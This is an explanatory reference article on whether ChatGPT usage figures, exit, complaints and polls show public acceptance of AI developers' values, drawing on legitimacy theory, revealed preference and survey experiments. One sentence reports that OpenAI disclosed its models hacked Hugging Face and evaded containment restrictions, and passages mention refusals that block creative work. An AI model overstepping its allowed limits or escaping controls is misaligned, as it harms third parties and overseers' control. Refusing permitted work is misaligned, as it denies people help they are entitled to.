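# Usage, market exit and opinion polls as evidence of public acceptance of AI values

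## What would count as evidence of acceptance

AI values are the rules and priorities that a developer gives an AI system about what to do, refuse, favour or say. Every widely used chatbot has them, and they affect whether it will explain how to pick a lock, how it describes a disputed election, and whether it tells a user that a business plan is bad. The company that builds the system usually writes them. Public use of the system may not show approval of these values, though observers often read it that way. People use an AI product, click "I agree", leave, complain, march and answer polls. Some of this behaviour may show that they accept the developer's values, but some may show only that the product is handy, that they have never heard of the rules, or that they have no better alternative.

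In December 2022, Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, described a training method built around a written list of principles, or "constitution". The legal scholar Abiri quotes several of these principles in *Public Constitutional AI* (2024). One had the model reconsider answers that were "harmful, unethical, racist, sexist, toxic, dangerous, or illegal". Another dealt with answers unsuitable for young children, and a third with answers that were controversial or objectionable by commonsense ethical standards. Training then rewarded outputs that fitted the principles and penalised those that did not. It aimed to produce a model that would follow the principles even in unforeseen situations.

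Some of these principles are easier to agree with than others. Hardly anyone defends toxic answers in the abstract, but an adult might well object to answers trimmed to suit a child. A developer that steers a model away from controversy has to decide what is controversial, which is a political decision, because a border or a religious practice can be settled in one country and bitterly disputed in another. Abiri objects less to any single principle than to a private company writing the list on its own and in effect asking the public to trust it with "deeply consequential political choices". So a person can agree with every line of a constitution and still think this company should not have written it for everybody.

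### Two senses of legitimacy

Arguments about public approval are usually arguments about legitimacy, a word with two senses. A power has sociological legitimacy if people believe it is rightfully held, and normative legitimacy if it is rightfully held, whatever people believe.

The sociological sense of legitimacy goes back to Max Weber, the early twentieth-century German sociologist. According to the entry *Political Legitimacy* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Weber held that every system of authority rests on a belief among those who obey, and his account is usually read as having no normative criteria. The constitutional lawyer Richard Fallon, whom Abiri quotes, likewise describes legitimacy in this sense as a belief, "whether warranted or not", that a claim to authority deserves respect or obedience for reasons beyond self-interest.

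A good survey could in principle settle whether people hold such a belief, but not whether the belief is true. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, illustrate this with facial recognition. Someone who calls it illegitimate for the police to identify suspects that way is saying that the practice is wrong, not predicting what a poll would find, so a poll showing 80% support would not refute her. They also point to Volkswagen, Wells Fargo and Enron, all of which the public mistakenly regarded as upstanding companies until their misconduct came out.

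### Agreeing and going along

Even the sociological question is harder than it looks, because people can go along with a power without thinking it justified. From here on, acceptance means that someone who knows of the values in outline judges it right, or at least permissible, for the developer to set them as it has. Acquiescence means going along with the values from habit, resignation or lack of choice, without making that judgement.

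In a 1970 article, the British sociologist Michael Mann drew a similar distinction between pragmatic acceptance, in which people comply because they see no realistic alternative, and normative acceptance, in which they have taken on the moral expectations of the ruling class and regard their own lower position as legitimate. Mann was arguing against the theory that liberal democracies are stable because their citizens share values. He reviewed survey findings from Britain and the United States and found that working-class people complied even though their commitment to those values was patchy and inconsistent. Pragmatic acceptance is the same as acquiescence, while normative acceptance is closer to acceptance in the present sense but requires more, since a user can think a developer's rules permissible without adopting them as her own.

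Moral and prudential reasons for obeying are hard to tell apart from outside. In *The Legitimation of Power*, the political theorist Beetham (1991) argues that people nearly always obey for a mixture of the two, and he concedes that the balance in any one situation may be difficult to determine. The difference becomes visible when circumstances change. His example is Eastern Europe in 1989, where the communist regimes had lost their legitimacy well before they fell. The threat of Soviet invasion kept them in power, and they collapsed once Gorbachev made clear that the invasion would not come.

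The comparison is limited because no one uses military force to make people use a chatbot, but it suggests a test. If users only acquiesce to a product's values, most should leave quickly once they have an easy way out, whereas users who accept the values should mostly stay. Observing people who can't easily leave therefore can't distinguish acquiescence from acceptance.

### What acceptance can do

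Suppose an observer could show that people accept a developer's values, or that they had performed some act of consent. Three accounts of legitimacy disagree about what this would imply for the developer's right to set those values.

Beetham gives the most weight to people's conduct. On his account, power is legitimate to the extent that it conforms to established rules, that beliefs shared by the dominant and the subordinate can justify those rules, and that the subordinate have expressed their consent in action. Legitimacy comes in degrees and can fail at any of these three levels. As an example of failure at the second, he argues that Britain's first-past-the-post elections were losing legitimacy because their results had drifted away from the votes cast, in a society that believed in representation. People's beliefs had not changed, and the weakening began before they publicly acknowledged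 it. By the same reasoning, a developer's rules could conflict with what its users think fair while no opinion poll showed discontent, because few users had looked at the rules.

For this reason, he thinks it is a mistake to judge whether power is legitimate by asking people if they believe it is. He looks instead at public evidence, which consists of the law, the society's known values, and acts that the society understands as consent, such as signing a contract, swearing an oath, voting, or publicly acclaiming a leader. These acts matter because they help make power legitimate, whether or not they reveal anyone's beliefs. A contract signed purely out of self-interest is as binding as any other. On this theory, an act can therefore add to a company's legitimacy without providing any evidence of acceptance. People who cite user numbers tend to treat adding to legitimacy and showing acceptance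 as the same thing.

Beetham did not write about software, but his distinction between contractual and expressive consent helps settle whether using a chatbot confers legitimacy. Contractual consent contains a promise about the future, and the motive behind the promise makes no difference. Opening an account on a company's terms at least resembles this, though consent theory includes separate objections to counting such clicks. Everyday use promises nothing, so if it counts at all, it is expressive consent, like rallies and mass campaigns, where people show support through what they do. Expressive support carries no obligation, so people have to keep renewing it, and it weakens when they act for their own advantage. Most people use a chatbot for their own advantage, to get a letter drafted or code fixed, and no convention treats a request for a recipe as a vote on the developer's refusal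 policy. Usage figures therefore confer very little legitimacy, even on the theory that gives the most weight to actions. Silence is no better, and Beetham calls the view that people consent if they are not openly protesting "quite inadequate".

Beetham has a further reservation that applies well to the AI market. Liberal societies treat an agreement as voluntary if people could choose between superiors, as a worker chooses between employers, even though the worker has much less choice about whether to have an employer. A chatbot user may likewise have several companies to pick from but still have to deal with some company's rules at work or at school. Picking the company with the mildest rules is not an endorsement of the arrangement, though Beetham admits that social convention tends to treat it as one.

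Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, defines legitimacy as the widespread belief among those subject to a power that it is exercised rightfully, so legitimacy depends on their recognition and not on any property of the system. He credits this definition to Beetham, but Beetham spends his opening chapter attacking it and describes Weber's influence on the subject as "an almost unqualified disaster". If Abiri is right, finding out what people believe about a developer's authority would show whether that authority is legitimate in the sociological sense, whereas on Beetham's view the belief is neither necessary nor sufficient for legitimacy.

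Abiri adds a distinction between usefulness and authorisation. Social media gave people wider access, lower barriers to speaking and organising, and far greater reach, and the public went on using it. Over the same years, people increasingly asked why a handful of firms should set the conditions of online speech. This is a historical argument and does not measure how many users shared those doubts, but it shows that heavy use can coexist with a dispute over the right to rule. Better procedures did not resolve that dispute. Meta, the owner of Facebook, set up a court-like Oversight Board to review its moderation decisions. Abiri argues that such bodies can legitimate how a company moderates speech, but not why that company should hold the power in the first place.

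Abiri also reports a finding that should worry anyone who relies on belief as evidence. Fu, Xu and Zhang found that in China, legal form alone, without guarantees of rights or independent courts, made respondents see a policy as more legitimate, even when the policy was the censorship of online speech. The effect was smaller than that of fair treatment, such as giving people a hearing. A developer could presumably gain legitimacy in a similar way by publishing a solemn document with numbered articles, whether or not the document constrained anyone. Abiri calls this danger "legitimacy-washing".

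Stone and Mittelstadt study automated decision systems, which help decide things like who gets a job interview or who stays in jail before trial. They argue that legitimacy depends on whether the people in control have met the conditions that make their power morally permissible. When public belief tracks those conditions, as it often does, it can serve as a "rough heuristic" for legitimacy, but it can't be the standard itself. They argue that belief is especially likely to be wrong about automated systems, partly because these systems seem objective and partly because companies keep their workings secret.

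The cause that matters most for interpreting usage figures is what Stone and Mittelstadt call embeddedness. The more an institution becomes part of daily life, the more reluctant people are to reconsider whether it should have its power. Repeated dealings make it seem normal, and people judge it less harshly and tend to overlook unethical conduct. Stone and Mittelstadt take this from earlier research and do not test it on AI systems, and a chatbot that helps with homework is quite different from a bail algorithm. If the effect does carry over, dependence on a product would make users less likely to object, observers would read the lack of objection as approval, and the heaviest users would be the least reliable judges. But heavy users have also run into the most refusals and odd answers, so they know the most about how the system behaves. Finding out which effect is larger would require evidence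 other than usage counts.

Stone and Mittelstadt still think public belief matters, because companies need the public's cooperation to keep operating. A loss of belief puts pressure on them, as the campaigns against sweatshop labour at Nike and Apple did, but belief does not prove that a company's power is rightful. In *Legitimate power, illegitimate automation*, the peer-reviewed version of the article, Stone and Mittelstadt (2025) find that consent can legitimate some automated systems but faces serious difficulties, and that democratic authorisation is more promising and broadly applicable. On that view, even flawless evidence that users accept a company's values would not fully settle whether the company has the right to set them.

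There are positions in between. *Legitimacy between Acceptance and Acceptability* (Cozzaglio, 2022) ties a regime's legitimacy both to its subjects' acceptance and to whether its power is acceptable, so their beliefs count but don't decide everything. That seems the sensible way to treat public signals about AI, but someone has to show that acceptance exists before anyone can say how much it matters.

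### Four tests for a signal

To help sort the signals, this reference uses its own set of four questions, named object, knowledge, choice and coverage. The theorists above raise most of the underlying worries separately, but none proposes this set, and nobody has validated it as a measuring instrument.

One test is the signal's **object**, meaning whether it is about the AI's values. A person who renews a subscription because the chatbot writes good spreadsheet formulas has shown that they find it useful, but not that they authorise its values. Likewise, someone who cancels over the price has not shown that they reject those values.

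To accept an AI system's values, people need to know at least roughly what they are. They don't need to have read a whole constitution, just as a citizen can accept a country's criminal law without having read the statutes. But a user who doesn't know that the developer has told the system to favour some answers over others has not judged that instruction.

Whether continued use is evidence of acceptance depends partly on whether users had a bearable alternative. They may not have had one even if rival products exist. If the rivals follow much the same rules, or if switching means losing years of saved work, people who stay may only be putting up with the assistant's values. An employee whose firm has bought one assistant for everyone has hardly made a choice.

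One test of the evidence is its **coverage**, meaning whose signal it is and who is missing from the count. In most historical societies, Beetham notes, only some of the subordinate were qualified to give consent, and men assumed they could give it on behalf of their wives, children and tenants. Modern political legitimation has to be open to everyone in principle, but a count of users leaves out people affected only by others' use, such as a job applicant whom someone else's AI system screened out or a person whose photograph a stranger fed into an image generator.

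A signal that fails one of these tests may still be good evidence of something else, such as satisfaction with the product. Some failures are also easier to fix than others. Pollsters can partly correct respondents' lack of knowledge by telling them what the rules are, but analysts cannot add people who are missing from a company's usage data.

### Why staying is weaker evidence than leaving

The tests sort signals by kind, and the likelihood ratio measures how much a signal should change an observer's mind. This ratio is the probability of the behaviour among people who accept the values, divided by its probability among people who reject them. Multiplying the observer's initial odds by the ratio gives her updated odds, so a ratio of one leaves them unchanged.

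In an example with invented numbers, a chatbot has 1,000 users, of whom 500 accept its values and 500 reject them. Over a year, 90% of the accepters keep using it, as do 80% of the rejecters, because it is useful and switching is a nuisance. This leaves 450 accepters and 400 rejecters, so the probability that a randomly chosen remaining user accepts the chatbot's values is 450/850, or about 53%. A full year of continued use has therefore raised the probability of acceptance by about three percentage points, from 50%. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.8, or 1.125.

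Of those who left, 50 were accepters and 100 were rejecters. The probability that any one of them is a rejecter is therefore 100/150, or about 67%, up from 50%. Leaving is the better evidence here because it is rarer and because rejecters do it twice as often as accepters, which gives a likelihood ratio of two in favour of rejection. The company could still truthfully announce that 85% of its users had stayed, even though half the population rejects its values.

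Use by millions of people over many weeks does not by itself show that they accept the values. The weeks are not independent. An observer who treated each of 52 weeks of use as new evidence with a ratio of 1.125 would end up more than 99% sure that the user accepts the values, when she had only watched one habit continue. Adding more users would not make the inference reliable either. To estimate the share who accept from the 85% who stayed, she must know what share of rejecters stay, which hardly anyone measures, and a small error in that figure changes the estimate greatly. If 80% of rejecters stay, half of the users accept the values, but if 84% stay, only one in six does.

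The example also assumes that everyone has a view. Suppose instead that 200 of the 1,000 accept the values, 200 reject them and 600 have never thought about them, and that the 600 stay at the same 90% rate as the accepters. Then 880 people stay, of whom 180 accept the values, so knowing that someone stayed raises the probability that they accept the values only from 20% to 20.5%. Of the 120 who leave, 40 are rejecters, so knowing that someone left raises the probability that they reject the values from 20% to 33%. When this many people have no view, staying is almost no evidence of acceptance, and leaving is considerably weaker evidence of rejection than when everyone has one.

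The ratios vary, and the tests help to predict them. If an equally good rival appeared and users could switch in an afternoon, perhaps only 20% of the rejecters would stay. In the original population of 500 accepters and 500 rejecters, staying would then raise the probability of acceptance from 50% to 82%. Use can therefore be strong evidence of acceptance, provided that leaving is easy and people know what they would be leaving over. A price rise makes leaving weaker evidence of rejection, because it drives out accepters and rejecters alike. The more it dominates their reasons for leaving, the closer the ratio for leaving falls to one.

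The economist Albert Hirschman called leaving "exit" and complaint or protest "voice", and the same arithmetic applies to voice. Suppose that 1% of people who accept a particular rule complain about it, as do 10% of those who reject it. A single complaint then raises the probability that the person rejects the rule from 50% to 91%, while silence raises the probability that they accept it from 50% to 52%.

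## ChatGPT's weekly users as a revealed preference

OpenAI's ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in November 2023. The count rose to 300 million in December 2024, 800 million in October 2025 and more than 900 million in February 2026, according to the table of company announcements in IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026). At its developer conference on 29 September 2026, OpenAI put the figure at 1.2 billion, about one in seven people in the world. The Japanese edition of OpenAI's recap, *DevDay 2026 の振り返り* (2026), gives this as the total number of users, but chief executive Sam Altman said on stage that 1.2 billion people used ChatGPT every week, according to Engadget's live blog, *OpenAI Dev Day 2026* (2026).

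OpenAI has sometimes drawn modest conclusions from its user numbers. When it had 900 million weekly users, it wrote that the figures showed AI "becoming part of everyday life", which is hard to dispute. When it passed a billion in August 2026, it made a stronger claim in a blog post quoted by CTV News: "As people gain confidence in the technology, they use it more deeply." This suggests that use is a sign of trust, which makes it easy to conclude that users also approve of how the system behaves.

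There is a good case for treating ChatGPT use as a revealed preference. Answering a poll has no consequences for the respondent. A man can tell an interviewer that AI companies have too much power over what people read, then ask ChatGPT about his tax return that evening. He may have given the interviewer the answer he thought he ought to give, or made one up on the spot. Using ChatGPT takes time, and he will bear the consequences if the tax advice is bad. He has also seen when the system refuses and whether it lectures him, which many poll respondents have not. He could also have used a competing product. CTV News cites reports that OpenAI reached a billion weekly users later than it had hoped because rivals were competing harder.

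Growth also continued through a summer that was bad for OpenAI's reputation. Engadget recounts that by the time of the conference, the company had disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and had admitted to other incidents in which its systems got around restrictions meant to contain them. ChatGPT still gained 200 million weekly users in about two months, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*. If people minded how OpenAI's systems behave, one might expect growth to slow.

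### Samuelson's theory and its critics

Economists have a theory behind this preference for choices over opinions. In 1938 the American economist Paul Samuelson tried to explain what consumers buy without relying on utility, an inner satisfaction that earlier theories assumed and nobody could observe. He started from purchases, reasoning that if a shopper can afford either of two baskets of goods and takes one, she reveals that she prefers it to the other. The theory can be tested because it requires her choices to be consistent. If she takes basket A when she could have had B, she must never take B when she could have had A, a rule economists now call the weak axiom of revealed preference. In symbols, if she buys *x* at prices *p* when a different basket *y* would have cost no more (*p·y* ≤ *p·x*), then *x* must cost more than *y* at any prices *p′* at which she buys *y* (*p′·x* > *p′·y*).

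Suppose a buyer has $20 a month for one AI assistant, and she chooses assistant A over assistant B when both cost $20. If she later chooses B at the same prices, she has broken the axiom, and either her tastes have changed or she has no stable ranking. If she chooses B because A now costs $30, she hasn't broken it, since she can't afford A. The theory therefore already includes the choice test, because a purchase reveals a preference only over things the buyer could have had instead.

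Revealed preference fits a free chatbot badly. A shopper who spends $20 on one subscription cannot spend that money on another. Most people who use ChatGPT pay nothing, and although they give up some time and attention, they can use a free rival the same afternoon. IT之家 reports that OpenAI counted more than 100 million paying customers in December 2026, or about one weekly user in twelve. That figure includes seats that employers chose and bought for their staff.

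The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen criticised the theory on broader grounds. In articles from the 1970s, he argued that people sometimes act from commitment, doing what they think is right even if it leaves them worse off. A woman who drops the most useful assistant because she thinks its maker behaves badly is acting from commitment. So is her colleague who dislikes the assistant but keeps using it because the team agreed to. An observer who infers preferences from behaviour alone would conclude that the woman found the product poor and her colleague liked it.

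Sen later added that the options on offer can change what a choice means. His example is a polite dinner guest who leaves the last apple in the bowl but takes one if there are two. Her choice between an apple and nothing depends on whether there is a second apple, which violates the consistency that revealed preference theory requires, but her behavior isn't odd. Likewise, choosing one of several chatbots with much the same rules does not show approval of the rules they share.

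The philosopher Daniel Hausman objects that people choose based on both what they want and what they believe, so the same choice can come from different preferences. Romeo takes poison because he believes Juliet is dead, so his choice does not show that he preferred death to a life with her. Hausman accepts that choices are evidence of preferences, provided the observer knows what the person believed. A user who wrongly thinks her chatbot treats all political parties alike does not show, by using it, that she prefers a slanted one. The user count also does not show how many of the 200 million people who arrived during OpenAI's bad summer had heard about the hacking, or how many of those thought it had anything to do with the chatbot on their phone.

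### A good product with disliked values

Even without these difficulties, a well-informed user who freely chose between two assistants would be choosing a whole product. Suppose she scores model A at 10 for capability and −2 for its values, and model B at 7 and 0. A totals 8 and B totals 7, so she picks A despite disliking its values. An observer can infer from her choice only that her dislike of A's values is smaller than A's three-point lead in capability. The larger that lead, the more she could dislike A's values and still choose it.

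The same thing can happen to a whole market. Suppose 100 users agree on the capability scores and on B's values, but differ about A's. Twenty-five like A's values and score them at +1, 60 dislike them mildly (−2), and 15 dislike them strongly (−4). A's totals for the three groups are 11, 8 and 6, against 7 for B, so A wins 85 users even though 75 dislike its values. If B's developer then raises B's capability to 10, A keeps only the 25 users who like its values. Its share drops from 85% to 25% although no one has changed their mind about its values, because most of its earlier share came from its technical lead.

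These invented scores assume that people will trade values against capability, but some won't. Someone acting from commitment might refuse A however capable it is. Values and capability also overlap in practice. When an assistant's values lead it to refuse to help a novelist with a murder scene, she notices that it failed to do the job. If she leaves, she may well say that the product was no good.

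### What users say they choose and complain about

*Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) surveyed 388 people in late 2025, mostly through technology forums on Reddit and professional networks. For each assistant they used, respondents rated nine possible reasons for choosing it from 1 to 5, including its content policy. ChatGPT users rated interface design highest (4.06). Claude users rated suitability for their work highest (3.84), just ahead of answer quality (3.80), and DeepSeek users rated recommendations from other people highest (4.02). Only users of Grok, xAI's chatbot, rated content policy highest (3.69).

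The Grok result comes from 26 people, but it shows that some users pick an assistant for its values, or for what they have heard about them. Something else mattered more to most of the others. Habit also seems to matter. ChatGPT users who had started with it as their first AI tool rated their satisfaction 4.16 out of 5, while those who had come to it from another tool rated theirs 2.82. And 82.4% of respondents with complete data had used at least two assistants in the previous six months. These users can appear in more than one company's total, so if each company treated use as approval, the same person would be counted as endorsing sets of rules that may contradict one another.

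The survey also asked people to name the most frustrating limitation of AI chat models. Of 170 answers, 22.4% concerned hallucination (the model stating false things as fact) and 15.3% concerned content filtering, such as refusals and blocked creative work. So users do notice a model's values, at least enthusiasts like these respondents, four in five of whom use the tools daily. But Awan and colleagues coded the answers themselves without an independent check, and they treat the counts as rough indications of people's concerns. The question also asked only for complaints, so a parent who was glad of the filters could not say so.

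App-store reviews come from a wider public. Hossain, Jahan and Shammo (2026), in *What Users Think of Generative AI*, analysed 17,012 English-language reviews of six AI apps, nearly all from 2026. They used software to group the reviews by topic and to classify each one as positive, neutral or negative. The angriest topics had little to do with values:

| Topic | Number of reviews | Share negative |
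|---|---|---|
| Advertising | 65 | 91% |
| Signing in and accounts | 566 | 89% |
| Server errors | 163 | 83% |
| Subscriptions and pricing | 388 | 73% |
| Language and trust (mostly about DeepSeek) | 253 | 47% |

Even if ordinary users do care about AI values, this method could hardly have shown it. When two people coded a sample of 300 reviews by hand, their list of twelve themes included trust and privacy but not refusals or political slant. The software almost never agreed with the human coders on reviews about trust, and more than a quarter of all reviews fitted no topic. The sample also leans towards criticism, because Hossain and colleagues dropped reviews of fewer than ten words, most of which were praise.

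The study is better evidence that dissatisfaction with an app need not be dissatisfaction with its values. Claude had the largest share of negative reviews, at 47.7%. It was also the largest source of complaints about message limits and about signing in, where reviewers objected to handing over a phone number, partly because it had more reviews than any other app. These complaints can explain many of the one-star ratings without any objection to Claude's values, although someone who knows that its developer, Anthropic, stresses safety might guess that users found it preachy.

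### What a month without AI is worth

A count of weekly users gives the same weight to someone who opens ChatGPT once a week as to someone who works in it all day. Economists can measure how much people want a free product by asking what they would have to be paid to give it up. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) did this in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, surveying 1,491 AI chatbot users in the United States in July 2025 and 1,908 in March 2026. They asked each person whether they would give up all AI tools for one month in exchange for one randomly chosen payment of $1, $10, $20, $50, $100, $200 or $500.

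Together, the answers form a curve showing how many people would keep their access at each sum, though no single answer gives a person's exact price. The median is the sum at which half would give up access, and the mean is the area under the curve up to $500. Between the two surveys, the mean rose from $98 to $124.50 and the median from about $3.40 to about $11.40. Multiplying $124.50 by 115 million adult users and twelve months gives $172 billion a year, up from $116 billion.

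The mean is far above the median because a minority of devoted users accounts for most of the $172 billion. Half of users would give up every AI tool for a month for roughly the price of lunch, while 12% turned down $500. The typical weekly user's continued use reflects a fairly mild liking for the product, and is even weaker evidence that they accept its values.

The sums also don't measure acceptance of any one developer's rules, because the question was about giving up all AI tools at once. Someone who dislikes ChatGPT's refusals and likes Grok's permissiveness could ask for the same $100 as someone with the opposite tastes. The researchers found no significant difference in valuation between users of different tools. The figures also leave out harm and benefit to other people, and don't separate what people gain from AI from what they would lose by being the only one at work without it.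 Because no money changed hands, the answers are stated opinions, which revealed preference was supposed to improve on. Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave a check against real behaviour for later research.

A high valuation can make continued use worse evidence of acceptance. Frequency of use was the strongest predictor of how much people wanted in return for giving up AI. Other things being equal, regular users' median was about $37 a month higher than infrequent users', and using AI at work added about $9. Someone who needs AI to keep up with her job will ask for a lot to do without it, and she will also put up with a lot from the company that provides it. She is therefore likely to stay whether or not she accepts the AI's values, which moves the likelihood ratio for staying closer to one. The argument is weaker where she could easily move to a rival with different rules, and how easily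 users can switch differs a good deal between a casual user and a company.

### Resignation as a rival explanation

People may also keep using something they object to because they have stopped expecting to change it. Nora Draper and Joseph Turow, who study media and privacy, called this "digital resignation" in their 2019 article *The corporate cultivation of digital resignation*, which describes people who want to control what companies know about them but feel unable to. They argued against the common industry view that people who hand over their data must think the exchange is fair.

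Their evidence came partly from a 2015 survey of 1,506 American internet users, which Turow and Draper ran with Michael Hennessy. It asked whether people wanted control over what marketers could learn about them online, and whether they had come to accept that they had little. The researchers classed the 58% who agreed with both statements as resigned. Respondents who knew more about what marketers do with data were, if anything, more likely to give up their own for a discount. So even when informed people went along with data collection, that did not mean they approved of it. Draper and Turow also argue that companies encourage resignation, for instance by filling privacy policies with jargon and giving intrusive practices reassuring names.

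Resigned users make usage figures especially hard to interpret, because they would pass the knowledge test and still not accept the values. It is much less clear how many chatbot users are resigned. Hossain and colleagues cite a 2025 survey of 48,000 people in 47 countries, in which 66% used AI regularly but only 46% were willing to trust it. If both percentages describe the same respondents, at least 20% used AI regularly without being willing to trust it. This could be resignation or sensible caution, since a person can check a chatbot's facts without feeling that anyone has imposed anything on her.

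The idea of resignation may also apply only in part to AI. People seldom see their data being collected, but they do see an assistant refuse a request, and they can put the same question to another assistant within a minute. A proper test would adapt the two statements from 2015: "I want a say in what AI systems refuse and favour" and "I have come to accept that I will not get one". People who agreed with both would count as resigned. If researchers then offered them real control over what the systems refuse and favour, and they changed nothing, it would look doubtful that they had been resigned.

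### When use would be good evidence

Use would be much better evidence if the products on offer differed only in their values. Researchers can create that situation with hypothetical products. In the example of the single user, suppose they raise B's capability gradually. She stays with A as long as B scores below 8 and switches once it scores above 8, so she would give up two points of capability for A's values. In practice, researchers would have people choose repeatedly between imaginary assistants that vary in speed, accuracy, price and content policy, then estimate from the answers how much each feature matters. Awan and colleagues propose such a study. In their own survey, they asked paying users how they would react to a 25% price rise, but not how they would react to a change in the content rules. More than half of ChatGPT's paying users said they would downgrade, switch or stop if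 the price rose.

A developer could run the experiment on real behaviour by offering the same model at the same price under two sets of rules, one strict and one permissive, describing both in plain words and letting people switch with a click. Many users would never touch the setting, so the developer should start a random half on each set. Suppose that after a month 70% of those who started on the strict rules are still on them, and 40% of those who started on the permissive rules have switched to the strict ones. If people switch only to get the rules they prefer, 40% of users prefer the strict rules, 30% prefer the permissive ones, and 30% keep whichever they are given. A company that gave everyone the strict rules and counted who stayed would report 70% support, because it would include the people who would have kept either set.

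Grok's users come closest to this in the survey data, since they rated content policy above every other reason for choosing it. Their use is some evidence about values, but only about what they want for themselves. A teenager may prefer the assistant that will write his homework while agreeing with his teachers that it shouldn't, and users may reward a chatbot for flattering them without thinking that it should. Even the two-setting experiment would measure only which rules people like to live with. Researchers would have to ask people whether they also think it right for the developer to write those rules, including for those who never use the product.

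## Products people buy but would rather nobody had

Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked people to put a price on going without AI for a month while everyone else kept it. Most purchases are also individual decisions that leave other people's purchases unchanged. That hardly matters for a lawnmower, but it matters a great deal for a product that is unpleasant to be without once everyone else has it. People may willingly buy such a product and still prefer that nobody had it, which makes the market a collective trap.

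### TikTok and Instagram on campus

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, looked for such traps in experiments with more than 1,000 American college students. Economists usually value a product by comparing life with it to life without it, holding everyone else's use fixed. When a share *X* of other students use TikTok, a student gets *u*(1, *X*) from using it and *u*(0, *X*) from staying off it. At a price *p*, she uses TikTok if *u*(1, *X*) − *p* is greater than *u*(0, *X*). She is in a trap if *u*(1, *X*) − *p* is also less than *u*(0, 0), which is what she would get if nobody used it. Most earlier research assumed that *u*(0, *X*) stays at zero however far a product spreads, which rules out traps from the start.

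A 2024 draft of the same title by Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues describes how they measured both comparisons. They announced a study in which students would deactivate their accounts for four weeks in return for money, and said they would check profiles and phone-usage screenshots. Each user chose between keeping her account and being paid various sums to deactivate it, until her price, the lowest payment she would accept, was known to within a $20 range. A computer would then draw the real offer, and a selected student would deactivate only if the offer was above her price. Honest answers served her best, because overstating her price could lose her a deal she wanted and understating it could commit her to one she didn't want.

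The researchers asked each student for three prices. The first was for deactivating her account alone, and the second was for deactivating it when all other participating students at her university had also been asked to do so for pay. The third was for deactivating every participant's account, including her own, a decision that one randomly selected student would make for everyone. The researchers would pay the others exactly what they required, so she need not worry about their losses. She first chose without being offered money. If she chose the shutdown, the researchers offered her money to keep the accounts open, and the amounts she refused showed how much she valued the shutdown.

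Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), in *Product market traps in social media*, restate the published results for people who used the platforms:

| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Average payment required to deactivate alone | $55 | $47 |
| Average payment required when others are asked too | $39 | $37 |
| Average sum users would give up for everyone to deactivate | $24 | $6 |
| Share who wanted everyone to deactivate | 60% | 46% |

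The average TikTok user therefore wanted $55 to quit while the rest of the campus stayed, but would have paid $24 for everyone to quit. Quitting together was worth $79 more to that user than quitting alone. For Instagram, the difference was $53.

The fall from $55 to $39 is a network effect, a change in a product's value to one person caused by other people using it. A bigger network can raise the price people ask for leaving by making the product better or by making life without it worse. A telephone becomes more useful as more people get one, but that alone doesn't trap anyone. People are trapped only if the network makes life without the product worse, which the third price detects.

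### How many users were trapped

The trap is clearer for TikTok than for Instagram. In the 2024 draft, whose averages match the published ones, the median TikTok user would have given up $10 for the shutdown, while the median Instagram user would have needed $10 to agree to it. Instagram's negative average therefore depends on a minority of users who strongly wanted the shutdown.

Bursztyn and colleagues also asked whether people would prefer to live in a world without each platform, and the ranking of the platforms reversed. 33% of TikTok users and 57% of Instagram users said yes. At least 27% of TikTok users must therefore have wanted a four-week shutdown on their campus without wanting TikTok gone from the world. Some may have wanted only a month off together. Depending on the platform and the question, between a third and three-fifths of participating users rejected a product they were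 using.

The participants were also not typical users. Only 57% of the TikTok users and 46% of the Instagram users who began the survey agreed to join the deactivation study, and 72% of the active users in the final samples were women. Those who refused probably like the platforms more than those who agreed. Even so, 39% of the Instagram users who refused would have preferred a world without Instagram.

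The shutdown never happened because it depended on recruiting two-thirds of the students at a university, and the researchers did not manage this anywhere. Bursztyn and colleagues admit that their wording may have come close to deception. Participants in the Instagram wave put the chance of reaching two-thirds at 45% on average. Those who thought it more likely were no less keen on the shutdown, so disbelief probably did not create the result. When the same questions were asked about navigation apps, users valued the apps' existence and only 5% of respondents preferred a world without them, so the method does not lead people to reject whatever product they are asked about.

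Addiction is a rival explanation. A student who can't stop scrolling has reason to want TikTok gone whatever her friends do. The Hamilton Project's *Event recap—Understanding the costs of social media* (2026) reports an estimate by the economists Allcott, Gentzkow and Song that addiction drives about a third of social media use. Bursztyn and colleagues asked users who wanted a world without a platform why they still used it. For Instagram, 76% mentioned fear of missing out and 11% mentioned addiction. For TikTok, the figures were 40% and 33%. Addiction may therefore explain a good part of the TikTok result, but it doesn't explain why so many people wanted to be paid to leave by themselves yet would have given up money to have everyone leave.

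Daily users of TikTok know what it is like, so their decision to use it is fairly well informed. They were also free to delete the app, but they could not choose what many of them preferred, which was for nobody to have it. User counts also leave out the people most opposed. Among non-users, 83% would have paid something to have TikTok deactivated on campus and 56% to have Instagram deactivated, although the Instagram figure comes from only 25 people.

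### Parents and AI for schoolwork

Three of the same economists later studied AI. *Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents' educational decisions* (Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with parents of 13- to 18-year-olds. The main one, in spring 2025, had 993 American participants. The product was a three-month subscription to Claude Pro, Anthropic's paid chatbot plan, worth $60, for the teenager's schoolwork. Parents stated the most they would pay for it if 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of other teenagers in their state used AI. One parent in a hundred would get either the subscription or a random cash bonus, whichever she had valued more.

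Parents offered $1.83 more for each ten-percentage-point rise in use by other teenagers. As use rose from 20% to 80%, their offers increased by about $11, or more than 60%. They might have assumed that a popular product must be a good one. To check this, the researchers told some parents in another group that about 40% of teenagers in their state used AI, and told the others that about 80% did. The higher figure did not significantly change parents' opinions of Claude Pro's quality or the share who wanted AI banned from schools.

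In the main experiment, all parents read that AI improves students' writing while they use it. A random half also read that high-school students with access to GPT scored nearly 20% lower in quantitative reasoning when later tested without it. These parents went from expecting AI to improve students' skills to expecting it to damage them, while the other parents stayed optimistic. The information also raised the share who would prefer that no student be allowed to use AI, from 44% to 57%. But the parents who read it offered only 36 cents less for the subscription, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

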